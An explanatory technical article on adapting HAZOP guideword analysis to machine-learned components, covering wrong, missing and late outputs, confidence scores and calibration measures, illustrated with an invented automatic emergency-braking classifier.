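# Guidewords for the outputs and confidence of learned models, and how those outputs contribute to hazards

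## Guideword analysis and what a trained model emits

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method for finding dangers in a design. A team of engineers pairs each quantity that matters in the system, such as the flow in a pipe, with a short prompt called a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "late", and asks what would happen if the system departed from its design in that way. Engineers in the chemical industry developed the method in the 1970s, and others have since applied it to railways, medical robots and software.

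Safety researchers now also apply HAZOP to learned components, meaning parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a classifier that labels the objects in front of a car. An analyst can treat the classifier's outputs like any other quantities. A label can be wrong, missing or late, and its confidence score can be too high. However, HAZOP requires a statement of what the system should do, and often no such statement exists for a trained model.

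### The method on one pipe

The standard account of the procedure is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The procedure starts from the design intent, the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies for each quantity. The IEC calls these quantities properties, but most practitioners call them parameters. A guideword names one type of departure from the intent, and combining it with a parameter gives a deviation.

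Suppose a pipe carries cooling water to a chemical reactor, and the design intent is 100 litres a minute. The parameter is flow. In the teaching grid of common combinations in Borrelli's *HAZOP* (2015), "more" gives high flow, "less" low flow, "none" no flow and "reverse" reverse flow. The team takes one of these, say no flow, and looks for causes, such as a stopped pump or a valve left shut. It then works out the consequence, in this case that the reactor overheats. Next it looks for safeguards, meaning anything already in the design that would prevent or limit the overheating, such as a low-flow alarm or a standby pump. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends a change. It records this as one row of a worksheet and goes on to the next guideword.

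Software versions keep the same structure. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which adapts HAZOP to computer-based systems. Its worksheet has columns for the guideword, the deviation, possible causes, effects, means of detection and protection, and justification or design recommendations.

The team asks about no flow before anyone knows why the flow might stop. This order suits trained models, because engineers can rarely explain why a model got a particular input wrong. For fault trees (diagrams that trace a system failure back to its causes), the textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a model's mistake as a basic event and breaking it down no further. A guideword analysis can likewise start from "the label is wrong" and follow the consequences without explaining why the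 network made the mistake.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), another common worksheet method, starts from the components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and traces every failure forward to its effect on the system. HAZOP starts from the parameters, a contrast that *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) draws. HAZOP can therefore find problems in a plant where no part has broken.

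Sources disagree on whether FMEA suits learned components at all. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that it does not, because the technique assumes hardware parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures are systematic and follow from the design. The chapter *Planning for Mistakes* calls FMEA a natural fit, since an analyst can always assume that the model may be wrong. But it also warns against treating a model's mistakes as random, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Khlaaf's objection is strongest when someone wants a failure rate from the worksheet, and a HAZOP can start without one.

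### Deviation, error, failure and hazard

These four words are close to synonyms in everyday speech, and a hazard analysis goes wrong quickly if they stay that way.

A deviation on a worksheet is a possibility. It need not have happened, and it need not be bad, since IEC allows for deviations with desirable consequences. An error is an actual discrepancy, which Electropedia's *error* (2024), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, defines as one between a computed, observed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. A "pedestrian" label on a lamp post is an error in this sense. Usage varies, and Khlaaf, following a software engineering standard, uses "error" for an erroneous state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result.

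Khlaaf adopts a definition of failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function, or the inability to perform it within specified limits. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell add in *Dependability and its Threats* that a service can also fail when the system complies with its specification, because the specification did not adequately describe the function. This case matters a good deal for learned components.

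A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to harm, such as a car approaching a person without braking. A wrong label is not a hazard by itself.

*Planning for Mistakes* uses an example to distinguish the terms. A driverless train uses a vision model to check whether anybody is standing in the doorway, and the door also has a pressure sensor. If the model misses a passenger, that is an error, and one can fairly call it a model failure. The passenger is trapped only if the pressure sensor also fails or an operator has manually overridden the safety systems. The hazard is a door closing on someone with nothing left to stop it, and the trapped passenger is the resulting failure of the train as a system.

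Khlaaf argues that a system can meet its specification and still do harm, so a hazard does not need an error. Many errors also lead to no hazard. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, describe a Tesla whose display showed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. They judge this unlikely to be hazardous, because the spurious truck would disappear as the car drove on. They are more concerned about another Tesla, which took the moon for an amber traffic light. Depending on the road and on how near the light seemed, the car might slow down where other drivers don't expect it, and someone could run into the back of it. Both cars mistook something in the sky for something on the road, but whether such a mistake is dangerous depends on the surroundings. The worksheet that Molloy and McDermid propose therefore has a column for the situation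 beside the one for the hazard.

### What comes out of a model

A guideword needs a parameter, and Guiochet warns that the whole study depends on which parameters the team picks. Too many parameters also cause problems. For one task of a robot that helps patients stand up, applying six guidewords to each of nine conditions produced 54 possible deviations. IEC expects some cells in a grid of parameters and guidewords to stay empty, and has the study leader choose the sensible combinations beforehand.

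In a guideword analysis of a trained model, the parameters are the things the model passes to its consumer, the software or person that acts on them. They depend on the task.

| Output | Example | One way to depart from what was intended |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "pedestrian" for an object on the road | the wrong class |
| Box | a rectangle around a person in a camera image | a rectangle that covers half the person |
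| Number | the speed of a pedestrian relative to the car | the wrong sign: approaching, not receding |
| Action | a speed command for a train | too fast for the curve |
| Text | a suggested reply to an e-mail | off topic, or rude |

Which guidewords are meaningful depends on the kind of output. "More" has a clear meaning for a speed but none for a single label drawn from two classes, unless the analyst stretches it to mean too many objects with that label. Text is the hardest case because a reply can go wrong in ways that can't be expressed as a quantity. *Planning for Mistakes* lists several, including replies that are incomprehensible, misspelled, impolite or gender-biased.

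Most models attach a confidence score to the output, which estimates the chance that the output is correct. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a model that is 93 per cent certain that an object is a pedestrian, and caution that such measures are often not statistically robust. In a calibrated model, labels with a score of 0.93 are right about 93 per cent of the time. A model can be poorly calibrated even when most of its labels are correct. The score is a parameter in its own right because a consumer may act on it, for example by braking at 0.93 and waiting at 0.55.

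The last parameter is the time of arrival, which is easy to leave out because it is not part of the output. A signal takes time to reach the sensor and the software takes time to process it, so every output describes the world as it was slightly earlier. An overloaded computer lengthens this delay.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies guidewords to data collection, labelling and the functional layers of the network, as well as to the system around it. It calls the problems found on those inner levels latent hazards, because they cannot lead directly to an accident. A mislabelled training image causes harm later, through one of the model's outputs. In the underwater vehicle that the paper studies, for instance, a detector locates a dock and a path planner steers by the result.

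The component that uses a model's output often cannot easily detect errors in it. Molloy and McDermid point out that the decision-making part of an autonomous vehicle has to treat the perceived scene as true because it has no other source to check it against. A correct braking routine will therefore respond incorrectly when it receives a wrong label.

### An invented example: emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a common vehicle function. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) describes a system that uses sensors to detect objects on the road, warns the driver of a collision risk and applies the brakes partly or fully. The version below and its numbers are invented and not based on any manufacturer's design.

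A car's sensors pick out candidate objects on the road ahead. Ten times a second, a classifier labels each candidate "pedestrian" or "other" and gives the label a confidence score. The score is always between 0.5 and 1, because the classifier divides a total of 1 between the two labels and reports the label with the larger share. Labels that score at or above a threshold of 0.7 are accepted and go to the braking logic, which is the consumer. The rest are withheld. The braking logic brakes for a "pedestrian" in the car's path and does not brake for an "other".

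The braking logic can stop the car in response to "pedestrian, 0.93" but does not act on "pedestrian, 0.62". At 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), the car covers about 1.4 metres between successive labels.

The parameters are the label, the score and the time of arrival. Before applying the guidewords, a team has to ask what the intended value of a label is, whereas for the cooling pipe it already knew the intended value was 100 litres a minute.

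### What an output deviates from

IEC treats the design intent as the baseline of the examination, and the value of the study depends on that intent being complete and accurate. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* similarly warns of gaps between an implementation and the analysts' understanding of it. With a learned component the gap is there from the start because, as Molloy and McDermid note, developers do not explicitly specify and implement what the component does; the model learns it from data. Someone can write "label every pedestrian as a pedestrian", but that only restates the goal, and no document specifies which patterns of pixels count as a person half hidden by a parked van. *Planning for Mistakes* makes the general point that for many tasks even the correct prediction is unclear.

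The analyst therefore has to supply the reference. One candidate is ground truth, meaning what is really there. Molloy and McDermid base their method on it. They look for a "hazardous internal system state", in which the system's model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. The difference has to be significant because every such model lags behind the world and is only as detailed as its sensors allow. Ground truth suits labels, boxes and measured numbers, but nobody on board has access to it while the car is moving, and a suggested e-mail reply may have no ground truth.

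A requirement can serve as the reference instead. For the invented car, the requirement might be that a label reach the braking logic within 100 milliseconds, and any single label either meets it or does not. Requirements on correctness are harder to apply to a single output. If the classifier must recognise 99 out of 100 pedestrians, one missed pedestrian does not breach the requirement, so a worksheet that uses it as the reference has no row for that miss.

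The remaining reference is the consumer's need, meaning what the braking logic must receive, and by when, for the car to behave safely. Molloy and McDermid use this reference for time, so "late" in their list means later than safe behaviour requires, whereas in the standard it is relative to the clock. Their example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before the impact, which counts as late even without a written deadline. The car in the invented example would cover about 17 metres in that time.

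Whether an output counts as a deviation can depend on the reference it is compared with. Suppose a cyclist crosses in front of the invented car and the classifier outputs "other, 0.95". If the people who labelled the training images reserved "pedestrian" for persons on foot, the output is correct against ground truth and breaches no requirement about pedestrians. The braking logic accepts it and the car drives on. The output is wrong only against the consumer's need. Conversely, Molloy and McDermid show a crossing where a detector found one pedestrian and missed another partly hidden behind the first. The miss is an error against ground truth, but they consider the behaviour arguably safe because the detector had found the person most exposed to the traffic.

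If a team writes the reference next to each deviation in the worksheet, it will at least notice when two members have different references in mind. In the braking example, the label needs both ground truth and the consumer's need as references, as the cyclist case shows. The time of arrival is compared with the consumer's need, or with a requirement derived from it. None of these references suits the score well. A single "0.93" has no true value to look up afterwards, because the object either was a pedestrian or was not, so an analyst can find fault with the score only by looking at many labels together.

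## Published guidewords for wrong, missing and mistimed outputs

Once a team knows what to compare a label or an arrival time with, it still needs guidewords. It can choose from four published lists: one for chemical plants, one for software, and two that researchers adapted for learned components. The lists overlap heavily, but the same word can mean different things in different lists.

### The four lists

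Molloy and McDermid set out the classical HAZOP words before revising them. "No" is a complete negation of the design intent. "More" and "less" are changes in quantity. "As well as" and "part of" are changes in quality, such as oil arriving with the cooling water or the water arriving without its additive. "Other than" means complete substitution, and "reverse" means the logical opposite. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, while "before" and "after" refer to the order of events.

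SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, has five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and value. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), which credits the method to Pumfrey's work of 1999, defines them in terms of a service, here a communication between parts of a system. An omission is a service that never arrives, and a commission is one that arrives when nothing required it. A service can be early or late against a fixed deadline or relative to other events. "Value" means that the data are wrong in any way. Molloy and McDermid explain that so few words were enough for software because a message has little to examine beyond whether it exists and what value it carries.

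The aviation paper adds that analysts may need guidance on interpreting the five words, and perhaps extra words. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* gives this guidance for a robot that holds patients in position. It uses "early" for cases such as the robot responding before a task condition is met, and extends "value" to physical outputs such as excessive force. Many of the hazards in that study came from premature or mistimed actions and from misreadings of the system's state, so there is good reason to keep "early" on a list even though it sounds harmless compared with "late".

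Molloy and McDermid considered SHARD too simple for cameras because it implicitly assumes flows like single numbers, and an image is far richer. They went back to the classical words and checked whether each made sense for a perception system. They kept "more" because a system can report more objects than the scene contains, for instance when glass buildings produce reflections. Their example is a detector for the painted centre lines of runways and taxiways, which also picked up the joins in the concrete. "Reverse" makes no sense as a flow from the computer back to the sensor, so they redefined it as a change of sign in a number. They dropped "before" and "after" because they care about what the system identifies in the scene, not the order in which it identifies each thing. They added "intermittent" for an object that the system identifies, misses and then identifies again.

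Qi and colleagues expected most classical guidewords to still apply in their method, HILLS, but suspected that these would not cover some deviations specific to machine learning. For the model-building stage, they redefined "more" and "less" to refer to the amount of data, and "part of" to refer to an incomplete definition or setting. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable".

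Most of this HILLS vocabulary describes data or training. "Perturbed" means that an outside attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" means that nobody can label part of it. "Wrong", "invalid" and "incomplete" could describe an output, but the worked tables apply "wrong" mainly to earlier steps. For example, a "wrong label" is a mistake by the person labelling the training images. The rows closest to describing an output are "no localisation" and "wrong localisation", where the underwater vehicle loses or mistakes its position. "Invalid" may be the most useful addition for outputs, because its definition includes conflict with other components. It would fit a camera that reports a clear road while the radar reports an obstacle. Molloy and McDermid also discuss such conflicts, but have no guideword for them.

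The table arranges the lists by kind of departure. Its last column includes only the guidewords that HILLS adds or redefines, and their placement is approximate. HILLS also uses classical guidewords such as "no".

| Departure | Classical HAZOP | SHARD | Molloy and McDermid | HILLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing where something should be | no, not | omission | no, not | |
| Something where nothing should be | as well as | commission | as well as | |
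| Too much or too many | more | value | more | more (amount of data) |
| Too little or too few | less | value | less | less (amount of data) |
| Only some of what should be there | part of | value | part of | part of, incomplete |
| Something else instead | other than, instead | value | other than, instead | wrong, invalid |
| The opposite | reverse | value | reverse (change of sign) | |
| Too early or too late | early, late | early, late | early, late | |
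| Out of order | before, after | early, late (relative) | | |
| Comes and goes | | | intermittent | |
| Altered by an attacker | | | | perturbed |
| Impossible to label | | | | incapable |
| Confidence too high or too low | | | | |

### How an output can be wrong

The guidewords "value" and "wrong" are very general, so it helps an analyst to have more specific kinds of wrong output in mind.

A false negative is a failure to report something that is there. In the invented car this can happen in several ways. The sensors may never pick the person out as a candidate, so the classifier has nothing to label. The classifier may label the person "other". Or it may output "pedestrian" with a score below 0.7, so the system withholds the label. Molloy and McDermid draw a similar distinction between objects that a system fails to detect, detects but rejects because it cannot classify them, and misclassifies.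 The braking logic does not respond in any of these cases, but the remedies differ.

SHARD makes the first step of this analysis difficult because the guideword depends on how the service is defined. If the service is delivering a message, labelling a person "other" is a "value" deviation, since a message arrived on time with the wrong content, but if the service is detecting pedestrians, the same event is an omission. The distinction matters for safeguards because software can easily check whether a label has arrived, whereas a false "other" looks the same as a true one.

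A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as a lamp post reported as a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid note that braking for no obstacle can cause a tail-end collision. They recommend that a team derive from this hazard a limit on how often the perception system may report objects that do not exist.

A wrong class is a separate kind of error only when there are more than two labels. With "pedestrian" and "other", every mistake is either a missed pedestrian or a false detection of one. If the car also had a label for cyclists, calling a cyclist a pedestrian would be neither, since the system still reports a person on the road. This error can still cause harm because, as Molloy and McDermid point out, a vehicle may use the class to predict where an object will go next.

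An output can also be true but too general. "Road user" is a correct label for a child on foot, but it is not specific enough for a planner that must estimate how fast the child can move or turn. The output matches ground truth, so the deviation appears only when the output is compared with what its consumer needs. The classical guideword "part of", meaning a loss of quality, would describe this deviation quite well, but Molloy and McDermid have redefined it as a false negative, and none of their other guidewords fits.

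A numeric output can have the wrong sign or the wrong magnitude. Molloy and McDermid analyse both errors for a radar-based emergency-braking system. If the radar reports too low a relative velocity for the vehicle ahead, the brake command comes too late. If it reports too high a velocity, the command comes too early and may frustrate the driver. If the sign is reversed, the command may not come at all.

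Their rows for distance show how easy it is to get such reasoning wrong. The worksheet lists braking too early as the consequence when the radar overstates distance, just as it does for velocity. This looks backwards, because a car that takes an obstacle to be farther away than it is will brake too late. Their worksheet for adaptive cruise control (which keeps a gap to the car in front) lists the car getting too close in that case. "More" is dangerous for distance but only annoying for velocity, so a team can't copy the consequences from one to the other.

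Some wrong values are physically impossible. A negative distance from a forward-looking radar would put the obstacle behind or inside the car, and Molloy and McDermid want the software to detect and reject it. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths at least in part because it failed to respond to "impossible" values.

An output with several parts can be right in one and wrong in another. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industrial settings, describes systems that produce the right diagnosis and the wrong action. It runs its checks in a fixed order and records which check failed first and every other check that failed, so that an early failure doesn't hide a later one. A guideword analysis likewise needs to record every guideword that applies to an output, because a label can be both late and wrong.

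### One missed pedestrian, four rows

Suppose two people are near a parked van, one on the pavement and one stepping into the path of the car. The classifier outputs "pedestrian, 0.93" for the person on the pavement and "other, 0.90" for the person in the road. The braking logic accepts both labels, so the car does not brake.

An analyst using Molloy and McDermid's list could record this under "no", because the system failed to identify a relevant element of the scene. "Less" also fits, because the system found fewer people than there were, although the definition refers to multiple false negatives and, read strictly, requires at least two missed people. "Part of" fits because the system failed to identify an element that was there. "Other than" fits too, since the list's example is a static object in place of a pedestrian. Recording all four would give the worksheet four rows for one hazard.

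Molloy and McDermid admit that the guidewords overlap, and they use one photograph, of pedestrians at a level crossing, to illustrate both "no" and "part of". They suggest that, with experience, analysts might be able to reduce these words to false positive and false negative. They would still keep "more" and "less" for errors in counting objects of one class. Until then, they expect analysts to notice when a word produces nothing new, such as "less" after "no".

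A guideword can be useful even if another one logically covers it. "Intermittent" is arguably a special case of "no", but Molloy and McDermid added it because an explicit word makes analysts consider the case. "Less" can be defended in the same way. "No" brings to mind one person whom the system misses, while "less" might bring to mind a school group of which the system finds half, and a car that steers around the half it found. Whether "less" deserves its own row depends on what uses the output. The invented braking logic responds to each label separately and never steers, so "less" adds nothing there.

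Redundant guidewords take time to check. Guiochet reports how often each word was useful in one robot project, PHRIENDS. Applying "no" to the messages between the robot and the people around it gave 91 deviations, and the analysts found an interpretation for 75 of them. "Early" also gave 91, but only 28 had an interpretation. Skipping "early" would have avoided checking the 63 that had none, but the team would have missed the 28 that did. The project did not use "part of" because its diagrams were not detailed enough to show parts of a message. Guiochet kept it on the list for systems where it would apply.

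Overlap between guidewords causes a different problem when several people's worksheets have to fit together. HILLS links causes and hazards found at different levels of the system partly by matching their guidewords. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guideword is quite subjective, that experts may use different words for the same cause, and that HILLS matches only identical words. A sensible compromise is to try all the words during the meeting, then record each missed pedestrian once, as a false negative, and note the words that led to it.

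### Does a longer list find more hazards?

An experiment could settle part of this by giving similar teams different guideword lists and counting the hazards each team finds. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) uses a similar design but compares whole methods, without varying the guidewords. Its 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system for avoiding traffic collisions. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts treat a system as a set of controllers and look for commands that would be unsafe. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA covered more distinct software safety requirements, but it took longer for analysts with little experience.

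*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is closer in subject, since it compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, its own extension for machine learning. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA took more time and was more complex. The paper attributes the difference to DeepSTPA modelling more control actions, including those taken during development, and so having more places where something can go wrong. This supports examining more of the system but provides little evidence about which guidewords to use. DeepSTPA's inventors also made the comparison themselves.

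Molloy and McDermid report no count of the hazards found with their ten guidewords. They expect the objection that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway, and reply that malfunctions in current vehicles show these problems reaching deployed systems. The malfunctions are good evidence that existing practice misses problems, but not that their list would have caught them. They say they are still gathering feedback by applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building. Guiochet doubts that anyone could formally demonstrate the relevance of a list, since no single technique finds every hazard.

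### The underwater vehicle's worksheet

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes a partly completed worksheet that shows what these words produce in practice. It covers a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as oil pipelines and wind-farm cables, and then docks by itself. Dong, Huang and colleagues first listed the mission's requirements, including recognising every asset due for inspection, avoiding collisions and keeping a minimum distance from each asset, and then looked for deviations from them.

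The part of the worksheet on the learned component covers the flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. It applies "too late" to the data flow, and "wrong value" and "no value" to the data value. These correspond closely to SHARD's late, value and omission. In the published extract, Dong and colleagues filled in only the "wrong value" row and deliberately left the other two blank.

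The cause in that row is misclassification. The consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, a collision with them and a failed inspection. The mitigations are acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability of the classifier for critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance if uncertain. The row gives the team a path from a classifier's mistake to a collision, which Dong and colleagues then build into a fault tree. But it groups every kind of misclassification together. Mistaking a pipe for a gas canister might spoil the inspection, while mistaking it for the docking cage might cause a crash. A team would have to separate these cases before it could say which classes are critical.

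The last mitigation, keeping a safe distance "if uncertain", works only if the vehicle can detect when it is uncertain. If the classifier is confidently wrong, the mitigation is not triggered. Qi and colleagues list the same mitigation against missing and wrong data from the camera. In both published tables, the uncertainty signal appears only as a safeguard, and no row covers what happens if it is too low.

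### The missing word

None of the four lists has a word for confidence, so the last row of the table is empty. In the invented car example, a person is in the car's path and the classifier outputs "pedestrian, 0.62". The label is correct and on time, and none of Molloy and McDermid's ten words applies to it. Yet the system withholds it, and the car drives on. The braking logic receives no pedestrian, so the guideword at that point is "no". Engineers who record only "no" in the worksheet will look for a classifier that fails to recognise people, although this one recognised the person.

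The omission is odd, because Molloy and McDermid note that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data. An analyst could try applying the classical guidewords "more" and "less" to the confidence score, but would need to know what the score should have been.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) uses questions instead of guidewords. One is how a system handles inputs of differing confidence and how it reports the confidence of its own output. The paper warns that later decisions are harder when a system can't convey its uncertainty. The question makes the analyst consider confidence, but only as an open question about design. A pair of guidewords would make the analyst consider a score that is too high and then one that is too low.

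*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) introduces a new set of HAZOP-style guidewords: "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". To test how well decision-makers understand a system, they are given 90 minutes to apply the words to it, without automated help, and come up with objections that nobody has yet recorded. The exercises also record the decision-makers' confidence, rather than the system's. They write it down beside their predictions before seeing each result from testers trying to break the system.

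*ADMITBench* describes both highly confident wrong advice, which can encourage people to rely too much on automation, and underconfident correct advice, which they may ignore. It treats these as things to measure when evaluating a model rather than as worksheet prompts, but an analyst could easily turn them into two guidewords.

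## Confidence as a quantity that can deviate

At least four guidewords apply to a confidence score. "More" means the score is too high for how often the label is right, which researchers call overconfidence. "Less" means the score is too low, or underconfidence. "No" means the label has no usable score. "Unstable" means the score changes when the input barely does, such as 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74 for the same pedestrian in three successive frames. In the invented car, the label would be "pedestrian" each time, but the system would accept it, withhold it and accept it again.

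An engineer can find a missing or jumping score by reading a log. The car's response to a missing score may depend on incidental details of the code. In most languages, checking whether an undefined number is at least 0.7 returns false, so the car would withhold the label. If a programmer had replaced missing scores with a default of 1, the car would accept the label.

The guidewords "more" and "less" are harder to apply because a single confidence score has no true value to compare it with. Most measures therefore compare the estimates for a whole dataset with the errors that occurred (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022, *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*).

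### Calibration as the reference

The usual reference for a score is the share of correct labels among all labels with that score. A model is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(correct | score = p) = p

The formula covers only the label that the model reports. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) distinguishes this from a stricter version, in which the probability given to every class must match that class's frequency. Suppose the invented car's classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 100 "pedestrian" labels, of which 95 are right, and to 100 "other" labels, of which 85 are right. In total, 180 of the 200 are right, which is the 90 per cent that the formula requires. But the "other" labels are overconfident, and a wrong "other" lets the car drive on towards a person.

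Object detectors need a different reference from models that label candidates something else has found, because nobody can count all the patches of empty background that a detector correctly ignored. Thetis' *Uncertainty consistency (calibration)*, a documentation page for a tool that evaluates AI models, therefore compares the score with precision, the share of reported objects that really exist. The result depends on how far a reported box must overlap the real object to count as a match. The page also cites research showing that the calibration error can differ between the centre of an image and its edges, where a person stepping off the pavement may first appear. A person whom the detector never reports has no score, so no measure of calibration includes them.

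### An invented test of 1,000 labels

Suppose a team runs the invented classifier on 1,000 candidates of known class and sorts the labels into three bands by score. Only the lowest band lies below the car's threshold of 0.7.

| Band | Labels | Mean score | Correct | Share correct | Score minus share | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 0.95 | 552 | 0.92 | +0.03 | 0.0180 |
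| Middle | 250 | 0.75 | 175 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Low | 150 | 0.55 | 99 | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.0165 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a table to one number. For each band b, it takes the difference between the mean score and the share correct, ignores the sign, weights the result by the band's share of the labels and adds everything up:

ECE = Σ (labels in b / all labels) × |share correct in b − mean score in b|

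For the invented test, this gives 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.11 = 0.018 + 0.0125 + 0.0165 = 0.047, so the score differs from the observed frequency by 4.7 percentage points on average.

Because the ECE has no sign, a team cannot tell from it which guideword applies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, also reports a signed gap, the mean score minus the share correct. In the invented test this gap is 0.840 − 0.826 = +0.014, which suggests mild overconfidence even though the classifier is clearly underconfident in the lowest band. A worksheet therefore needs the gap for each band, with "confidence too high" for the two upper bands and "confidence too low" for the lowest. Thetis also lists the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which here is 0.11. It can be a better warning than the ECE, which hardly changes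 when a small band deviates severely.

The ECE also depends on where the team draws the bands. If the team merges the middle and low bands, the merged band has 400 labels, with a mean score of 0.675 and a fraction correct of 0.685. The opposite deviations nearly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.022, although the classifier has not changed. Two published ECE values are therefore comparable only if the researchers used similar bands.

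Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would, by chance, show a gap of 0.05 or more between confidence and accuracy in a band of 250 labels somewhat less than one time in ten, so the overconfidence in the middle band is not firmly established. That calculation assumes the labels are independent. A car that labels the same pedestrian ten times a second collects 250 labels in 25 seconds, but those labels are far from independent.

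### Calibrated and useless

Suppose the classifier gave every label a score of 0.826, its average accuracy. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 82.6 per cent of the labels with that score are correct. But all 1,000 labels would pass the braking logic's threshold of 0.7, and the score would not distinguish the 174 wrong labels from the correct ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly and always states 0 per cent confidence has no calibration error, though it is worthless as a source of answers. A model that always answers correctly and always states 0 per cent confidence has a calibration error of 100 per cent, the maximum possible.

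A useful score must separate right labels from wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration. A common measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, and the score in the three-band test has about 0.70 if labels in the same band count as tied.

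Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, measured separation on a much harder task. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50 per cent likely to be within its reach, and state a probability of success for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, so the stated probabilities carried some information about which attempts would succeed. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if every probability had been twice as high as it should have been.

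The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. If every label in the invented test has its band's mean score, the Brier score is 0.133. The useless constant score of 0.826 has a worse Brier score, 0.144, although its ECE is better (0 against 0.047). ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure because a model gets the best expected result only when its score equals the actual probability that it is right. The constant score equals that probability on average across all labels, but not within any one band.

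### Where the scores come from

Most classifiers calculate their scores with a function called softmax. The network produces one raw number for each class, and softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1. With two classes, only the difference between the raw numbers matters. If "pedestrian" leads "other" by 2.6, the score for "pedestrian" is 0.93, and if it leads by 0.5, the score is 0.62. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that minor changes in the raw numbers can cause major changes in the scores because the exponential grows so quickly. Softmax does not ensure that predictions scored 0.93 are correct 93 per cent of the time. Whether they are depends on the training and has to be checked.

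Engineers often correct the scores after training. In temperature scaling, the simplest such method, they divide all the raw numbers by one constant, the temperature, which they choose to fit labelled examples held back from training. A temperature of 2 would turn the lead of 2.6 into 1.3 and the score of 0.93 into 0.79. Temperature scaling doesn't change the labels or, with two classes, the order of the scores, so it can improve calibration but not separation. It could not fix the invented classifier, because a temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps the two overconfident bands but makes the underconfident one worse.

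Another approach is to compare several answers to the same input. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately and run on the same input. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times, each time with different randomly chosen parts switched off. Both methods treat wide disagreement between the answers as uncertainty, and both need a lot of computation. In *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, Landgraf (2025) trained single "student" networks to imitate an ensemble's uncertainty estimates. On a task that combines labelling image regions with estimating distance, he reports uncertainty estimates as good as the ensemble's or better, with about a tenth of the computation.

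Language models can also report their confidence as part of their answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prompted each model to add a whole number from 0 to 100 to its answer. This works even when the provider does not give access to the model's internal probabilities. They caution that the number may partly reflect the prompt's phrasing and how the model follows instructions, rather than its actual uncertainty.

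Numeric outputs need a different kind of estimate, usually an interval. If a radar reports a closing speed with a 95 per cent interval, the true speed should lie inside the interval 95 times out of 100. A model can achieve this trivially with very wide intervals, which is the numeric counterpart of always stating the average accuracy. Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025) compared the measures used for such models in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*. They found that the measures often contradict each other, sometimes about whether the same correction had helped, and warn that this lets people pick the measure that makes their method look successful. A requirement such as "the speed estimate shall be calibrated" therefore means little unless it names the measure.

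### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

A low confidence score can have two causes. Wibbeke and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as variability inherent in the data, such as measurement noise, which more data cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more representative data or a more expressive model can reduce it.

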